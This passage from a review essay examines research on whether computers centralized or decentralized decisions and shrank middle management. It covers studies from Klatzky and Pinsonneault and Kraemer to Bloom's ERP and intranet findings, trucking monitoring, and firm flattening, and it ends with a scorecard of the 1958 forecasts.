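The findings on authority split more clearly by method than by date. Five of the sixteen studies compared authority across dozens or hundreds of organizations (Meyer, Klatzky, Blau and colleagues, Pfeffer and Leblebici, George). All five linked computing to decentralization, although Blau and colleagues found this only for on-site computers. The four studies that most clearly found decisions moving to higher levels of management (Hoos, Mann and Williams, Whisler, Crowston and colleagues) relied largely on interviews inside the organizations.

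Both groups could be right. Suppose that decentralized organizations buy more computers, because each department has its own budget, and that any organization becomes slightly more centralized after buying one. An interviewer who visits after the purchase will hear that more decisions are now made higher up. A survey taken in a single year (a cross-section) will find the most computers in the most decentralized organizations. The surveyor's only mistake would be to treat this difference between organizations as a change within them. Klatzky ruled out size and formal procedures as explanations for the correlation, but not the possibility that delegation came before automation.

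Interview studies can also mislead, because researchers may choose a firm where something dramatic has happened, and its managers may wrongly attribute changes to the computer. Crowston and colleagues mention cases, noted by Robey, in which an organization reorganized before it introduced its new system. The system cannot have caused the reorganization, although managers may have planned the two together. Researchers who visit a year after installation may also miss some effects, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the effects of investment in computers could take up to five years to appear in full.

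According to Pinsonneault and Kraemer, most of the studies also left "middle manager" undefined. Of the seven that pointed to fewer middle managers, only Hoos defined the term, and few of the other nine did. In some studies it could cover anyone from a shop-floor supervisor to a manager just below the executives. If a firm replaced the people who compile reports for executives with computers and hired more supervisors, one researcher could report a fall in its middle management and another a rise.

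Measures of computing were no better. Many researchers recorded only whether an organization had computers or how much it had spent on them, without distinguishing uses such as payroll and messaging. Later econometric work, including the survey by Bloom and colleagues, measured different technologies separately.

Zannetos and Sertel suggested that the confusion also arose because control over operations and decision-making can move in opposite directions. They defined control as checking how people use resources and stepping in when something goes wrong. For example, a head office may start checking a factory's figures every day and also let the factory manager choose the suppliers. Whether a researcher calls this centralization depends on whether they asked about control or decisions.

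Attewell and Rule reviewed the literature in 1984 and called the evidence "fragmentary and very mixed". They were puzzled that so many people wrote as if the effects of computers could be deduced from first principles. The case studies contradict one another only if computers must have the same effect in every organization, so Attewell and Rule wanted researchers to ask which conditions produce which effect. That would require comparing representative samples of organizations that differ in size, industry, the skill of their workers and how routine the work already was.

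Rule et al. interviewed managers in a representative sample of about 184 computerized private firms. Computers seemed to encourage managers to make decisions at a higher level of abstraction and to control the firm's affairs more closely and precisely. This supports the prediction that computers would strengthen management, and the sample is much better than Whisler's. But managers can control a firm more closely without centralizing its decisions, and they may see more precision in their control than their subordinates do.

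### Who controls the computers

Pinsonneault and Kraemer thought two conditions could explain most of the disagreement. One was the kind of work middle managers do. In a centralized organization, they mainly pass on information and make routine decisions, and a computer can do much of that work. In a decentralized organization, they mainly make decisions that need judgement, so a computer can do only a little of their work, which leaves them more time for the rest. This is close to Simon's argument about comparative advantage.

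The other condition was who controls computing, meaning who decides what to buy and what to use it for. Pinsonneault and Kraemer expected top managers to use computers to replace middle managers, partly to save money and partly because middle managers can withhold or distort the information they pass up. Middle managers, whose pay and status depend on the size of their units, would instead use computer projects to gain staff, equipment and expertise. Combining the two conditions gives four predictions for the number of middle managers:

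| | Centralized organization | Decentralized organization |
|---|---|---|
| **Top managers control computing** | Large fall | Small fall, perhaps only relative to other staff |
| **Middle managers control computing** | Small rise | Large rise |

In this scheme, whoever controls computing determines whether the number of middle managers rises or falls, and the organization's structure determines by how much. In the top right cell, executives would like to replace middle managers, but the software cannot do most of the job. In the bottom left, middle managers do work that is easy to automate, but they choose systems that create demand for the rest of their work.

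Pinsonneault and Kraemer cited Blau's result in support. They assumed that division managers controlled on-site computers and top managers controlled head-office ones. This is plausible, but the finding was about the location of computers, which King distinguished from control. The location may also have been a result of decentralization, if companies that already delegated to their plants let them have their own computers.

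The scheme also depends on an unflattering view of managers' motives. A middle manager under pressure to cut costs might use a computer to shrink the unit, and an executive might enjoy having a large hierarchy. Since Pinsonneault and Kraemer devised the scheme to reconcile existing studies, it needed new evidence.

The researchers began with a gas distributor they called Energy Inc., where they held fifteen interviews and checked them against company documents. Top managers there controlled both computing and most other important decisions. The company had seven levels of hierarchy, about 50 mainframe applications and more than 500 microcomputers. Until 1986 it had over 95% of its market, but then the government deregulated the industry, competitors arrived and profits fell. Top managers decided to give department heads more subordinates, along with computer systems to help them cope. One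 system let the head of operations see production data on gas appliances directly. The appliance section's middle managers, who had previously managed those data, were laid off two years later. Between 1988 and 1991 the number of middle managers in the company fell from 173 to 155, while total employment rose from 1,318 to 1,397.

The scheme predicts this for a centralized company, but most of the systems were already running before deregulation, and the company had not used them to cut managers. Pinsonneault and Kraemer concluded that top managers usually need some outside pressure before they make such cuts, which their table did not include. Deregulation might also have led to cuts without computers. The company they chose came from only one of the four cells, so the case could not show whether a decentralized company would have done the opposite.

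### The test on 155 cities

In a broader test, Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1997), in *Middle Management Downsizing*, surveyed 155 city governments. Overall, computing was associated with both more and fewer middle managers, as in the earlier literature. But when they separated the cities by structure, they found that more computing was associated with fewer middle managers where decisions were centralized and with more where decisions were decentralized. They concluded that the effect depended fundamentally on who controlled computing and whose interests it served, and also on what middle managers did.

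This is the best evidence from the period that the effect of computers depends on the organization, but it is less decisive about which feature matters. *The Impact of Information Technology on City Government in the United States* (Kraemer, Dedrick and King, 1995) described the result in terms of cities where control of computing matched control of everything else. *Exploring the Role of Information Technology in Organizational Downsizing* (Pinsonneault and Kraemer, 2002) described it in terms of control of computing alone. There were fewer middle managers where top managers controlled computing and more where middle managers did.

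The difference matters because the two kinds of control probably tend to go together. Suppose 70 of the 155 cities centralized everything, 70 centralized nothing and only 15 were mixed. The main pattern would then look the same whether control of computing mattered or only the wider structure did. Only the mixed cities could separate the two explanations. A city whose top managers run its computers but delegate most other decisions should lose some middle managers as it computerizes if control of computing matters, but gain some if only the wider structure does.

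The survey also covered only one point in time, so it cannot show whether middle managers controlled computing before or after they became numerous. A city may leave computing to its middle managers because they are already numerous and influential. City governments also differ from firms in ways that could affect the result. For example, they rarely face competitors, so the number of middle managers may grow more easily.

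Kraemer and colleagues thought that middle management grows in the normal course of bureaucratic life but usually shrinks only after a shock, such as losing a monopoly or a lot of revenue. If they were right, a survey's results depend partly on when it was done, for a reason that has little to do with technology. Researchers who visit during good years will find computers alongside growing middle management, while those who visit during a recession will find computers alongside layoffs.

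The 2002 study followed two medium-sized California cities from 1985 to 1995, long enough to observe the order of events. Pinsonneault and Kraemer held 73 interviews and read the cities' budgets every year. Both cities put computing under a manager who reported directly to the city manager, so who controlled it cannot explain the differences between them. "New City" invested heavily in up-to-date systems, while "Old City" lagged behind. From 1985 to 1990, when money was not especially short, both made only small cuts in staff. The larger cuts came after 1990, when a recession and lower federal and state revenues put both cities under strong pressure. New City used its systems to move people from middle management into operations, and from internal work into serving the public, and kept its services at the same level. Old City cut staff across the board, with little help from its computers.

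## Which technologies move decisions up, and which move them down?

A computer can help a clerk look up an answer, send the clerk's question to head office, or record how long the clerk spent on it. There are good reasons to expect these uses to move decisions in different directions, but the early studies mostly treated computing as a single thing.

Bloom and colleagues illustrate this with two jobs. A century ago, an ambassador to a distant country could decide on matters up to war and peace, because asking the government at home took too long. Faster communication now lets ministers send instructions at any time, so ambassadors seldom make major decisions. Nurses, by contrast, make more decisions than they used to. Easier access to information lets them diagnose and treat many complaints that once needed a doctor.

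### Knowing or asking

The theory behind this comes from the economist Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), which treats a hierarchy as a way to save on learning. People don't need a hierarchy when they can easily tell who knows the answer to a problem, as when someone with a faulty socket calls an electrician. But often they can't tell, and then it is more efficient for workers to learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to someone who knows more. In a law firm, for example, junior lawyers prepare the documents and partners add the expert knowledge.

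Bloom and colleagues use a simplified version with only workers and managers. They rank the kinds of problem that come up at work from the most common, at 0, to the rarest, at 1. A worker learns to solve everything up to some point *z* and asks a manager about the rest, so a higher *z* means more autonomy. Workers learn the common problems first because that leaves them with fewer questions to ask for the same amount of learning. *F*(*z*) is the share of cases that a worker can solve alone, and the remaining share, 1 − *F*(*z*), goes to the manager.

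The firm pays for both learning and asking. If it costs *a* to learn the whole range of problems, it costs *a·z* to learn part of it. If answering a question takes up *h* of a manager's time, and a manager costs *K*, each worker's questions cost *h*(1 − *F*(*z*))*K*. The firm therefore picks the *z* that minimizes

*a·z* + *h*(1 − *F*(*z*))*K*.

Each additional problem costs the same to teach workers but saves less than the last, because it comes up less often. The firm stops teaching when the next problem would cost as much to teach as answering the questions it would prevent. Each worker takes up *h*(1 − *F*(*z*)) of a manager's time, so the span of control, the number of workers one manager can serve, is 1 ÷ [*h*(1 − *F*(*z*))].

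### A worked example

Let *F*(*z*) = 2*z* − *z*², so that the most common half of problems make up three quarters of cases. Let *a* = 0.2, so that learning to solve every problem takes a fifth of a worker's output; *h* = 0.2, so that a worker who asks about every problem takes up a fifth of a manager's time; and *K* = 1, so that a manager costs as much as one worker produces.

The cost per worker, 0.2*z* + 0.2(1 − *z*)², is lowest at *z* = 0.5. At that point, workers pass a quarter of their cases up to a manager, so each uses 5% of a manager's time and one manager can serve 20 workers. The table shows what happens when the costs change.

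| | *a* | *h* | Worker knowledge, *z* | Cases passed up | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 25% | 20 |
| Cheaper communication | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 44% | 15 |
| Cheaper information | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 6% | 80 |
| Both costs halve | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 25% | 40 |

When communication gets easier, the firm teaches workers less and lets them ask managers more, so decisions move up. This lowers the cost per worker from 0.150 to 0.133, compared with about 0.138 if the firm kept workers' training the same and only saved some of the managers' time. When information gets easier to acquire, the firm teaches workers more, and decisions move down.

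In the last row, both costs halve and workers decide as much as before, but each manager serves twice as many workers. A researcher studying this firm would find that computers had a large effect on the number of managers but none on their authority. This may be part of why the older studies' findings on these two questions were so hard to reconcile.

Easier communication can narrow or widen the span of control. In the example, when *h* falls to 0.1, workers learn nothing and ask about everything, so a manager can serve only 10 of them. Since they cannot ask any more than that, further drops in *h* only save time, and the span widens again, returning to 20 at *h* = 0.05. The model therefore gives no general prediction about how communication affects spans, and counting subordinates is a poor way to test it.

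The effect of cheaper information depends on who gets it. *K* includes the cost of training the manager, so a new database that helps only managers lowers *K* and makes the firm rely on them more. In the example, lowering *K* to 0.8 reduces *z* from 0.5 to about 0.38. The claim that information technology decentralizes therefore holds when the technology reaches the people lower down.

Everyone in this model also wants the same thing. Workers ask for help whenever they should, managers answer honestly, and nobody enjoys power for its own sake. Leavitt and Whisler expected executives to use computers because they wanted more control over middle managers, and the model leaves out that motive.

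### ERP and intranets in 950 firms

To test the theory, Bloom and colleagues combined their telephone survey of plant managers with a commercial database of the software at the same firms. They looked at three technologies:

- ERP (enterprise resource planning) joins a firm's production, stock, order and finance data in one system. If a fire closes the supplier of a part, a plant manager with ERP can see how many parts are left and which orders are most urgent, reschedule production, and find another supplier.
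- CAD/CAM (computer-assisted design and manufacturing) helps production workers to solve design and machining problems themselves.
- An intranet, which here means private data lines between a firm's sites, makes it cheaper to ask headquarters and to receive instructions.

ERP could also count as communication technology, since headquarters can use it to send orders. To check this, Bloom and colleagues used two other researchers' survey of IT managers at 431 firms in Germany and Poland. On a scale from 1 to 5, the IT managers gave an average of 3.8 to the statement that ERP gave top managers more and better information, but only 2.8 to the statement that it sped up communication from the top. They thought ERP informed middle managers about as well as it informed top managers.

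The results mostly matched the theory. In the 2013 draft of the study, which covers 950 firms, plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy if their firm had ERP at all its plants than if it had none. If autonomy follows a bell curve, that difference would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Intranets were associated with about 0.19 standard deviations less autonomy for plant managers. CAD/CAM was associated with more autonomy for production workers and about 28% more people reporting directly to the plant manager, although it was rare, with an average presence of only 3%. Intranets were also associated with less autonomy for workers, but that result was too imprecise to rule out chance.

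The two effects on plant managers almost exactly cancel out, so a firm with both ERP and intranets would give its plant managers about as much authority as a firm with neither. Firms that had one were also somewhat more likely to have the other. A researcher who measured only total spending on computers would therefore probably find no effect on plant managers' authority. Bloom and colleagues found no clear relationship between autonomy and the number of computers per employee.

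The effects are small. Bloom and colleagues calculated the effect of a 60% increase in the use of ERP, which was roughly the gap in computing capital per hour worked between Europe and the United States. ERP would spread from 34% to about 54% of plants, and the average plant manager's autonomy would rise by 0.038 standard deviations. That would move the median plant up less than two percentile points in a ranking by autonomy. The same increase in intranets would reduce plant managers' autonomy by 0.040 standard deviations. Bloom and colleagues consider the ERP effect substantial because the share of employees with degrees would have to rise by 38% to match it, but this may only mean that the share of graduates also has little effect.

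### Does the software cause the difference?

These figures, like Klatzky's, come from comparing firms with one another, so they could also reflect a tendency of decentralized firms to buy ERP. That is less likely because ERP goes with more delegation and intranets go with less. A firm's general enthusiasm for technology, for example, would push both results in the same direction. Some other feature of firms would have to go with more ERP, fewer intranets and more delegation, and there is no obvious candidate.

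Bloom and colleagues also used instrumental variables, which affect whether a firm has a technology but do not otherwise influence who makes its decisions. For ERP, they used a firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the largest ERP seller, started in 1972. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, presumably because they heard about it sooner and could learn from neighbors that used it. For intranets, they used the price of a leased data line in each country, combined with how heavily each industry relied on such lines. If intranets centralize decisions, plants in the industries that rely most on leased lines should have more autonomy in countries where the lines are expensive, such as Poland, than where they are cheap, such as Sweden.

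Both instruments gave effects in the expected direction, but the effects were very large. ERP raised autonomy by 1.9 standard deviations, ten times as much as in the simple comparison and enough to move a plant from the middle of the ranking into the top 3%. Intranets lowered it by 2.8 standard deviations. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the simple comparison understated ERP's effect, either because ERP was measured with error or because decentralized firms find it harder to introduce, since they must first merge their databases. It seems more likely that the estimates are very imprecise. The ERP estimate comes from only 161 firms in continental Europe, and the intranet estimate was only weakly significant. When Bloom and colleagues used both instruments together on those 161 firms, the intranet effect could have been due to chance. They acknowledge that the instruments predicted the technologies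 less well than they would have liked.

Distance from Walldorf predicted whether a firm had SAP's software but not whether it had a competitor's, which suggests that this instrument was not just measuring a regional preference for ERP. The instruments therefore provide some evidence that ERP moves decisions down and weaker evidence that intranets move them up, but they do little to show how large either effect is.

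Bloom and colleagues compared their explanation with three others:

| If the main effect of the technology is that... | ERP and CAD/CAM should move decisions | Intranets should move decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People can find out more, or ask more cheaply | Down | Up |
| Units can coordinate directly with one another | Down | Down |
| Headquarters knows more about its subordinates | Up | Up |
| Software takes over routine tasks | Up, or to the machine | No clear prediction |
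| **What they found** | **Down** | **Up for plant managers, unclear for workers** |

Only the first explanation fits both columns. The second is disputable because Emery expected better coordination to strengthen the center. But if either kind of coordination explained the results, they should have been stronger in firms with more to coordinate. They were no stronger in multinationals, in firms with several lines of business, or at plants far from headquarters. The results also stayed the same after adjusting for how much of a plant manager's pay came from bonuses, a rough test of whether incentives explained them.

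The questions about workers' autonomy came from an earlier study by Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) on computers, workplace organization and the demand for skilled labor. It is part of the research on whether computers bring greater benefits when combined with particular ways of organizing work. Such studies usually take a firm's organization as given, so they can show that computers suit firms that already delegate, but not that buying computers leads a firm to delegate.

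In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of research on models of this kind, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg thought that the evidence so far had confirmed many of the models' main implications. But they also called the empirical literature "nascent". The theory has passed a few tests, with small effects, and could still describe only part of what computers do.

### Watching the work or the results

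Senior managers may keep decisions to themselves because they do not trust their subordinates, even when the subordinates know enough to decide. This is an agency problem, in which subordinates have their own aims and information. Computers can reduce it by letting managers see more, but whether managers then delegate more or less depends on what they see.

In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast (2002) distinguished between monitoring inputs, such as what employees do, and monitoring outputs, such as the profit they make. His example is a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions for the project there, checks that the manager carries them out, and pays a salary with a small bonus. It has little idea what a manager in Armenia should do, so it leaves most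 decisions to the manager there and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit.

Prendergast wanted to explain why employers often use more performance pay in riskier settings, although standard theory predicted less. The pattern is clear for sharecroppers and franchises, but not for executives. Of eleven studies of executives, three found more performance pay where risk was higher, three found less, and five found no relationship. Bloom and colleagues extend his argument to computers. Technology that measures results better should lead to more delegation, because the firm can let people choose their own methods and reward them for success, while technology that measures actions better should lead to less.

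This helps with the old dispute over whether close supervision makes it safe to delegate. Emery's view that it only centralizes was right about a head office that watches each action. But a head office that sees only the quarterly profit can't object to the individual choices behind it, and has little reason to ask about them if the profit is good.

Delegating in this way only works if the results are hard to fake. Prendergast points out that a project manager might doctor the accounts to keep a failing project going, because managers benefit privately from running it. If accounts are easier to doctor in Armenia than in Canada, paying managers based on profit becomes less attractive in Armenia, and the company may prefer to keep control. A computer system that makes accounts harder to falsify could therefore encourage delegation, even if it provides no information about how to build a bridge.

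### Computers in trucks

The best evidence on monitoring comes from American trucking, where some drivers own their trucks and others drive company trucks. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, Baker and Hubbard (2004) studied what happened to this division when companies began putting computers in trucks in the late 1980s.

A company driver on a long trip may drive fast and then take a long break, which is pleasant for the driver but wears out the truck. The company used to see only whether the truck arrived on time. A driver who owns the truck pays for the wear, so has a reason to drive at a steady speed. But owners also decide which loads they carry. When a dispatcher finds a load for the trip home, an owner can refuse it, look for a better one, or haggle. Companies therefore had to choose between careless driving and difficult negotiations.

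On-board computers for trucks came in two kinds. A trip recorder, which cost about $500, logged speed, braking and fuel use, and the company read the data when the truck came back. A more expensive system also showed dispatchers where the truck was and let them exchange short messages with the driver. Both kinds let companies check how their employees had driven, so companies had less reason to use drivers who owned their trucks.

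Baker and Hubbard used government surveys of about 19,000 trucks in 1987, when almost none had such computers, and 35,000 in 1992. Between the surveys, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. On trips of more than 200 miles, where drivers have the most scope to speed and then rest, it fell from 21.1% to 13.9%. To test whether the computers contributed, they divided the industry into narrow segments, such as long-distance trips with food in refrigerated vans from California. Driver ownership fell most in the segments that adopted the most computers. They estimate that the spread of computers was related to slightly more than a quarter of the overall fall.

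Two other results support their explanation. The link was stronger for trailer types that can usually carry a load on the trip home, for which using an owner-driver means more haggling. Trucks with computers also had better fuel economy, and the difference was larger for company drivers than for owner-drivers, who already had a reason to drive carefully.

The result depends partly on the statistical method. The main estimate uses only the 426 segments that had both kinds of driver in both years. When Baker and Hubbard used a simpler method on all 3,676 segments, the effect was small and could have been due to chance. They explain that nearly half of the segments had no owner-drivers in either year, so the share of owner-drivers there could not fall. A third method, also covering all the segments, reduces this problem by treating the share in each small segment as a rough estimate and moving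 it towards the average for trips of similar length. With this method, the spread of computers was again linked to a clear fall in ownership by drivers.

Truck drivers lost authority in two ways in this change. Companies could now check how fast their drivers drove, and fewer drivers owned their trucks, so fewer could turn down a load. A survey of delegation inside trucking companies would miss the second loss because the owner-drivers had worked for themselves. A survey of delegation inside companies would also miss the independent grocers who closed in the invented example, for the same reason.

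### Where the mechanisms conflict

The truck study does not fit the forecast by Malone and colleagues well. They expected computers to make firms buy more from outside, but trucking companies made less use of independent drivers after they got computers, because the computers reduced the cost of employing people as well as the cost of dealing with a market. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard 2003) found both effects in a different choice, whether manufacturers and other shippers used their own trucks or hired a trucking firm. Between 1987 and 1997, the computers' monitoring features pushed shippers towards using their own trucks, while the features that helped dispatchers match trucks with loads pushed them towards hiring. Malone and colleagues were right about the second effect, which came from cheaper coordination.

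Automation is another source of conflict. Bloom and colleagues point out that if a machine takes over the most routine problems in Garicano's model, workers decide less and managers decide as much as before. If a machine in the worked example handles every problem up to 0.3 on the scale, it deals with 51% of the cases, workers are left with 24%, and managers still get 25%. Workers have lost decisions to the machine, even though none have moved up the hierarchy.

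Klatzky found the opposite in state employment agencies, where automation went with more delegation. Both results are possible, depending on how the time saved by the machine is used. If workers in the example use it to take on twice as many non-routine cases, they use each thing they learn twice as often, so the firm gains from teaching them more, and *z* rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the firm instead dismisses half of the workers, those who remain also handle twice as many non-routine cases and should also gain autonomy, but those dismissed lose theirs. Automation reduces the autonomy of those who stay only if they handle the same number of non-routine cases as before.

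ERP is hard to classify for a similar reason. It gives plant managers more information, which should move decisions down, but it also gives headquarters more information, which can range from a plant's monthly profit to what each machine was doing at a given minute. Bloom and colleagues found that, on average, plant managers at firms with ERP had more autonomy over hiring, investment, new products and marketing. Some firms may still have used ERP to tighten control, and the pattern may differ for decisions the survey did not cover.

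Retail chains could well be one of the exceptions, because much of what a shop manager knows is about what sells, and the till already records that. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use Walmart as an example in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, where their model of AI depends on whether local knowledge can be recorded and moved. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive how loyal a customer was to peppermint ice cream. Walmart now analyzes detailed sales data from its stores at its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, and they argue that this can reverse the shopkeeper's advantage. The example describes what Walmart can know, and isn't evidence that its store managers have lost any particular decision. In Garicano's model, the analysis favors moving decisions up because it makes knowledge easier for headquarters to acquire. If Walmart gave store managers the same analysis,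 knowledge would become easier for them to acquire too, and the model would then favor leaving more decisions in the stores.

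## Did middle management shrink and authority rise, as forecast?

Leavitt and Whisler made their forecast for the 1980s, and researchers began to judge it as soon as the decade began. Scott Morton and Rockart (1983), in *Implications of Changes in Information Technology for Corporate Strategy*, saw little evidence that it had come true. Earlier reviewers had found a few changes in some organizations, but in almost 25 years there had been "nothing to become excited about".

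The two MIT researchers were not surprised, because firms had first used computers for accounting and then, from the mid-1960s, for taking orders and controlling factories. Faster paperwork gives a firm little reason to reorganize. They expected more from a "third era", then only a few years old, in which managers would use computers themselves to find data, analyze it and send it to one another. Their examples could have moved decisions away from the top of a firm or toward it. More than 1,000 people across IBM could consult its marketing database, while new "executive databases" let top managers look things up instead of relying on their staff.

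By 1988, opinion had changed. That November, 30 years after the original article, Lynda Applegate, James Cash and Quinn Mills wrote in the Harvard Business Review that the predictions now looked visionary. They cited an estimate that American organizations had shed more than a million managers and staff professionals since 1979. Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite another estimate from 1988, that computers had eliminated about two million middle-management jobs, almost a third of the country's total.

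Applegate and her colleagues described a large oil company that had cut its management by 40% and a manufacturer that had cut its middle management by 30%. Both then relied on new computer systems for much of the reporting and coordination the departed managers had done. But the oil company's president asked for the new system within weeks after the cuts, so the system cannot have caused them, though it may have helped the company operate with fewer managers.

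They also thought Leavitt and Whisler had missed that top managers could gain closer control while the remaining line managers made more decisions than before, as happened in both companies. This is possible if head office checks results but leaves methods to the managers, as in Prendergast's example of the project in Armenia. However, the evidence came from two companies that the authors had picked, and they did not measure who decided what.

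### The number of managers

The number of managers in the United States rose during the years when computers were supposedly eliminating a third of middle-management jobs. According to the economist Naples, managers went from 12.6% of nonfarm employment in 1989 to 13.6% in 1995. Their number grew by 52% between 1984 and 2000, while total employment grew by about 30%. Between 2000 and 2012, the number of managers grew by another 17%, while total employment grew by about 4%.

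The number of managers kept growing. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a government data series, shows 10.0 million full-time managers in 2000, 11.2 million in 2008 and 15.6 million in 2025. That is a rise of 57% in 25 years, about three times as fast as total employment. The number fell by about 4% after the 2008 financial crisis and by about 1% between 2023 and 2025.

The managerial share of employment depends on which survey is used. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey counted 20.9 million people in management occupations in 2025, or 12.8% of everyone employed, the same share as in 2024. *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026), based on the bureau's survey of employers, gives a share of only 7.2%. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed and relies on employers to classify jobs. For October 2026, the bureau gives a share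 only for a wider group that also includes business and financial staff such as accountants. That share was 19.5%, compared with an average of 19.0% in 2025.

Yerger, Kosicek and Soni (2022), in *Changes in Management Intensity, Management Wage Premium, and Employment Growth*, used the employer survey to compare 228 industries, which together had more than two thirds of nonfarm jobs. Managers made up 5.51% of employment in these industries in 2002 and 5.83% in 2020. The study found neither a sharp cut in lower and middle management nor a large expansion of management overall. The managerial share fell slightly in the median industry, from 5.5% to 5.1%, but rose from 10% to 12% in industries near the top of the range. Of the 23 industries with the highest shares in 2020, 14 were in information, finance, property and professional services. These are mostly office industries that use computers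 heavily, where the forecasters should have expected the fewest managers.

The total number of managers kept rising even as firms laid many off. *Middle Management Downsizing* notes that nearly all of the 1,000 largest American companies claimed to have downsized since the early 1980s. But a count of layoffs leaves out hiring. If one firm dismisses 100 managers and others hire 120, newspapers will probably report the 100 dismissals, even though the total rose by 20.

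Some of the growth in managers is also just a change in job titles. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?* summarizes an analysis of census data in which the number of supervisors, such as foremen and team leaders, has fallen since about 2000 while the number of managers has grown. Many employers seem to have renamed supervisors "managers", often without much change in pay or duties, partly to attract applicants and partly to avoid paying overtime.

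These figures group middle managers with chief executives and people who run a single restaurant, so middle management at large firms could still have shrunk. But the figures make it hard to believe that computers eliminated a third of middle managers nationwide.

### Fewer layers near the top

The best evidence on large firms comes from Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf's *The Flattening Firm* (2006), which used organization charts from a consultancy's surveys of more than 300 large American companies. Between 1986 and 1998, the average number of managers who reported directly to the chief executive nearly doubled, from about four. The number of positions between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by more than a quarter. Division heads who moved closer to the chief executive were also paid more, with a larger share in long-term incentives.

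These firms had become flatter, but Ewens and Giroud (2025) point out in *Corporate Hierarchy* that the surveys covered only the top layers. They の inferred the ranks of jobs throughout the hierarchy from job moves, using the online résumés of millions of employees at more than 3,100 public American companies from 2016 to 2023. If people often go from analyst to team leader and rarely the other way, team leader is probably the higher job. If they move about equally in both directions, the two jobs are probably in the same layer. By this method, the average company had ten layers, and companies became flatter over the period.

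The two sets of data cover different years and use different methods, so they cannot show how many layers a typical large firm has lost since the 1980s. Klein (2013), in *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy*, rejected the idea of a general trend towards smaller, flatter firms. He argued, as the truck studies also suggest, that technology lowers costs both inside the firm and in dealing with outsiders, so nobody can deduce its net effect on a firm's size and shape. But his doubts about flatter firms now look too strong, at least for large public companies.

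Removing a layer near the top also barely changes the number of managers. If all 300 companies had abolished the job of chief operating officer, the executive who runs daily operations for the chief executive, they would have removed 300 managers from a national total of many millions.

### Did flatter firms give more authority to those below?

Rajan and Wulf were inclined to see flattening as a form of delegation, because division heads were closer to the top, had better titles and earned more when the firm did well. But six years later, in *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012), Wulf used much the same charts to argue that flattening had often led to more control and decision-making at the top.

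Suppose a chief executive has five direct reports, one of whom is a chief operating officer in charge of eight division heads. If the firm abolishes the chief operating officer's job, the chief executive has twelve direct reports, and the firm has one fewer layer of management. The division heads are now closer to the top, but their new boss may want to discuss decisions that the chief operating officer used to leave to them.

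Wulf had two reasons for thinking that something like this had happened. First, chief executives with more direct reports spent more time inside the firm, in planned meetings with managers from several departments. Second, most of the additional direct reports were functional managers rather than division heads. Functional managers run a single activity, such as finance or marketing, across the whole firm. When a firm appoints a head of personnel for all its divisions, each division probably loses some say over personnel.

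Computers seem to have contributed to this. Guadalupe, Li and Wulf found that firms that invested more in information technology had more top managers for administrative functions, such as finance, law and human resources. The number of top managers for functions closer to the product, such as marketing and research, grew when firms concentrated on fewer lines of business. As functional managers joined the top team, the pay of general managers fell, which suggests that some work moved from general managers to functional managers. Guadalupe and colleagues called this "functional centralization".

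This evidence fits Leavitt and Whisler's picture of specialists at the top better than anything in the studies from before 1997. It is still indirect, because meetings and job titles don't show who approved a factory or chose a supplier, and it concerns chief executives and the managers just below them. Bloom and colleagues asked who made particular decisions and found only small and opposing effects on plant managers. A firm could easily take control of finance away from its division heads while its plant managers gained more freedom over hiring.

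### Competition as a rival cause

Even where firms became flatter, computers may not have been the main reason. In *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, Guadalupe and Wulf studied large American firms from 1986 to 1999, using as a natural experiment a trade agreement under which the United States and Canada began removing tariffs between them in 1989. Competition suddenly increased in industries that had high tariffs but changed little in those with low tariffs.

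Firms that faced more new competition removed more of the positions between the chief executive and the division heads, and gave the chief executive more direct reports. They also raised division heads' pay and tied more of it to results. Firms in industries with less new competition could buy the same computers, so cheaper computing probably doesn't explain the difference.

*Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* recounts that Guadalupe and Wulf also looked at technology directly. They found that firms that invested more in communication technology had more levels of management, and about as many direct reports to the chief executive as other firms. If that is right, large firms became flatter in the 1990s despite one of the decade's main technologies. Computers could still have helped managers cope with a flatter firm, as they did at the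 oil company. Competition also came before the cuts at the gas distributor that Pinsonneault and Kraemer studied.

Later software may have reduced the need for managers more directly. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies* follows 3,017 public American firms from 2010 to 2019. Some of them adopted tools such as Jira, which let team members see and coordinate one another's tasks. In the years after adoption, the managerial share of their employees fell by about 3% relative to other firms, which would take a firm from 15% managers to about 14.5%. Adopters' advertisements for non-managerial jobs also listed more of the skills needed to work without close supervision. Drucker had forecast roughly this change, but he expected a fall of two thirds.

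### The scorecard

| Prediction | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Planning moves up to specialists, and middle managers mostly apply rules (1958) | Half right, and late | Specialists joined the top team in the 1990s, but studies disagree on whether middle managers' work became more routine |
| Large firms recentralize (1958) | Right near the top, partly for another reason; unproven lower down | Chief executives became more involved, but competition caused some of the restructuring, and plant managers' authority changed little on balance |
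| Middle management splits into worse jobs and top jobs (1958) | Mostly wrong | Some division heads did move up, but there is little sign that most other managers lost pay or status |
| The line between the top group and everyone else hardens (1958) | Probably wrong | Large firms have many layers, and people still climb them |
| Large firms have under half the levels and at most a third of the managers by 2008 (Drucker, 1988) | Right direction on levels, wrong on managers | Levels near the top fell by a quarter in twelve years; the number of managers nationwide rose |
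| Decisions move down to specialists (Drucker, 1988) | Wrong near the top, unproven lower down | Many specialists gained authority by joining the top team |

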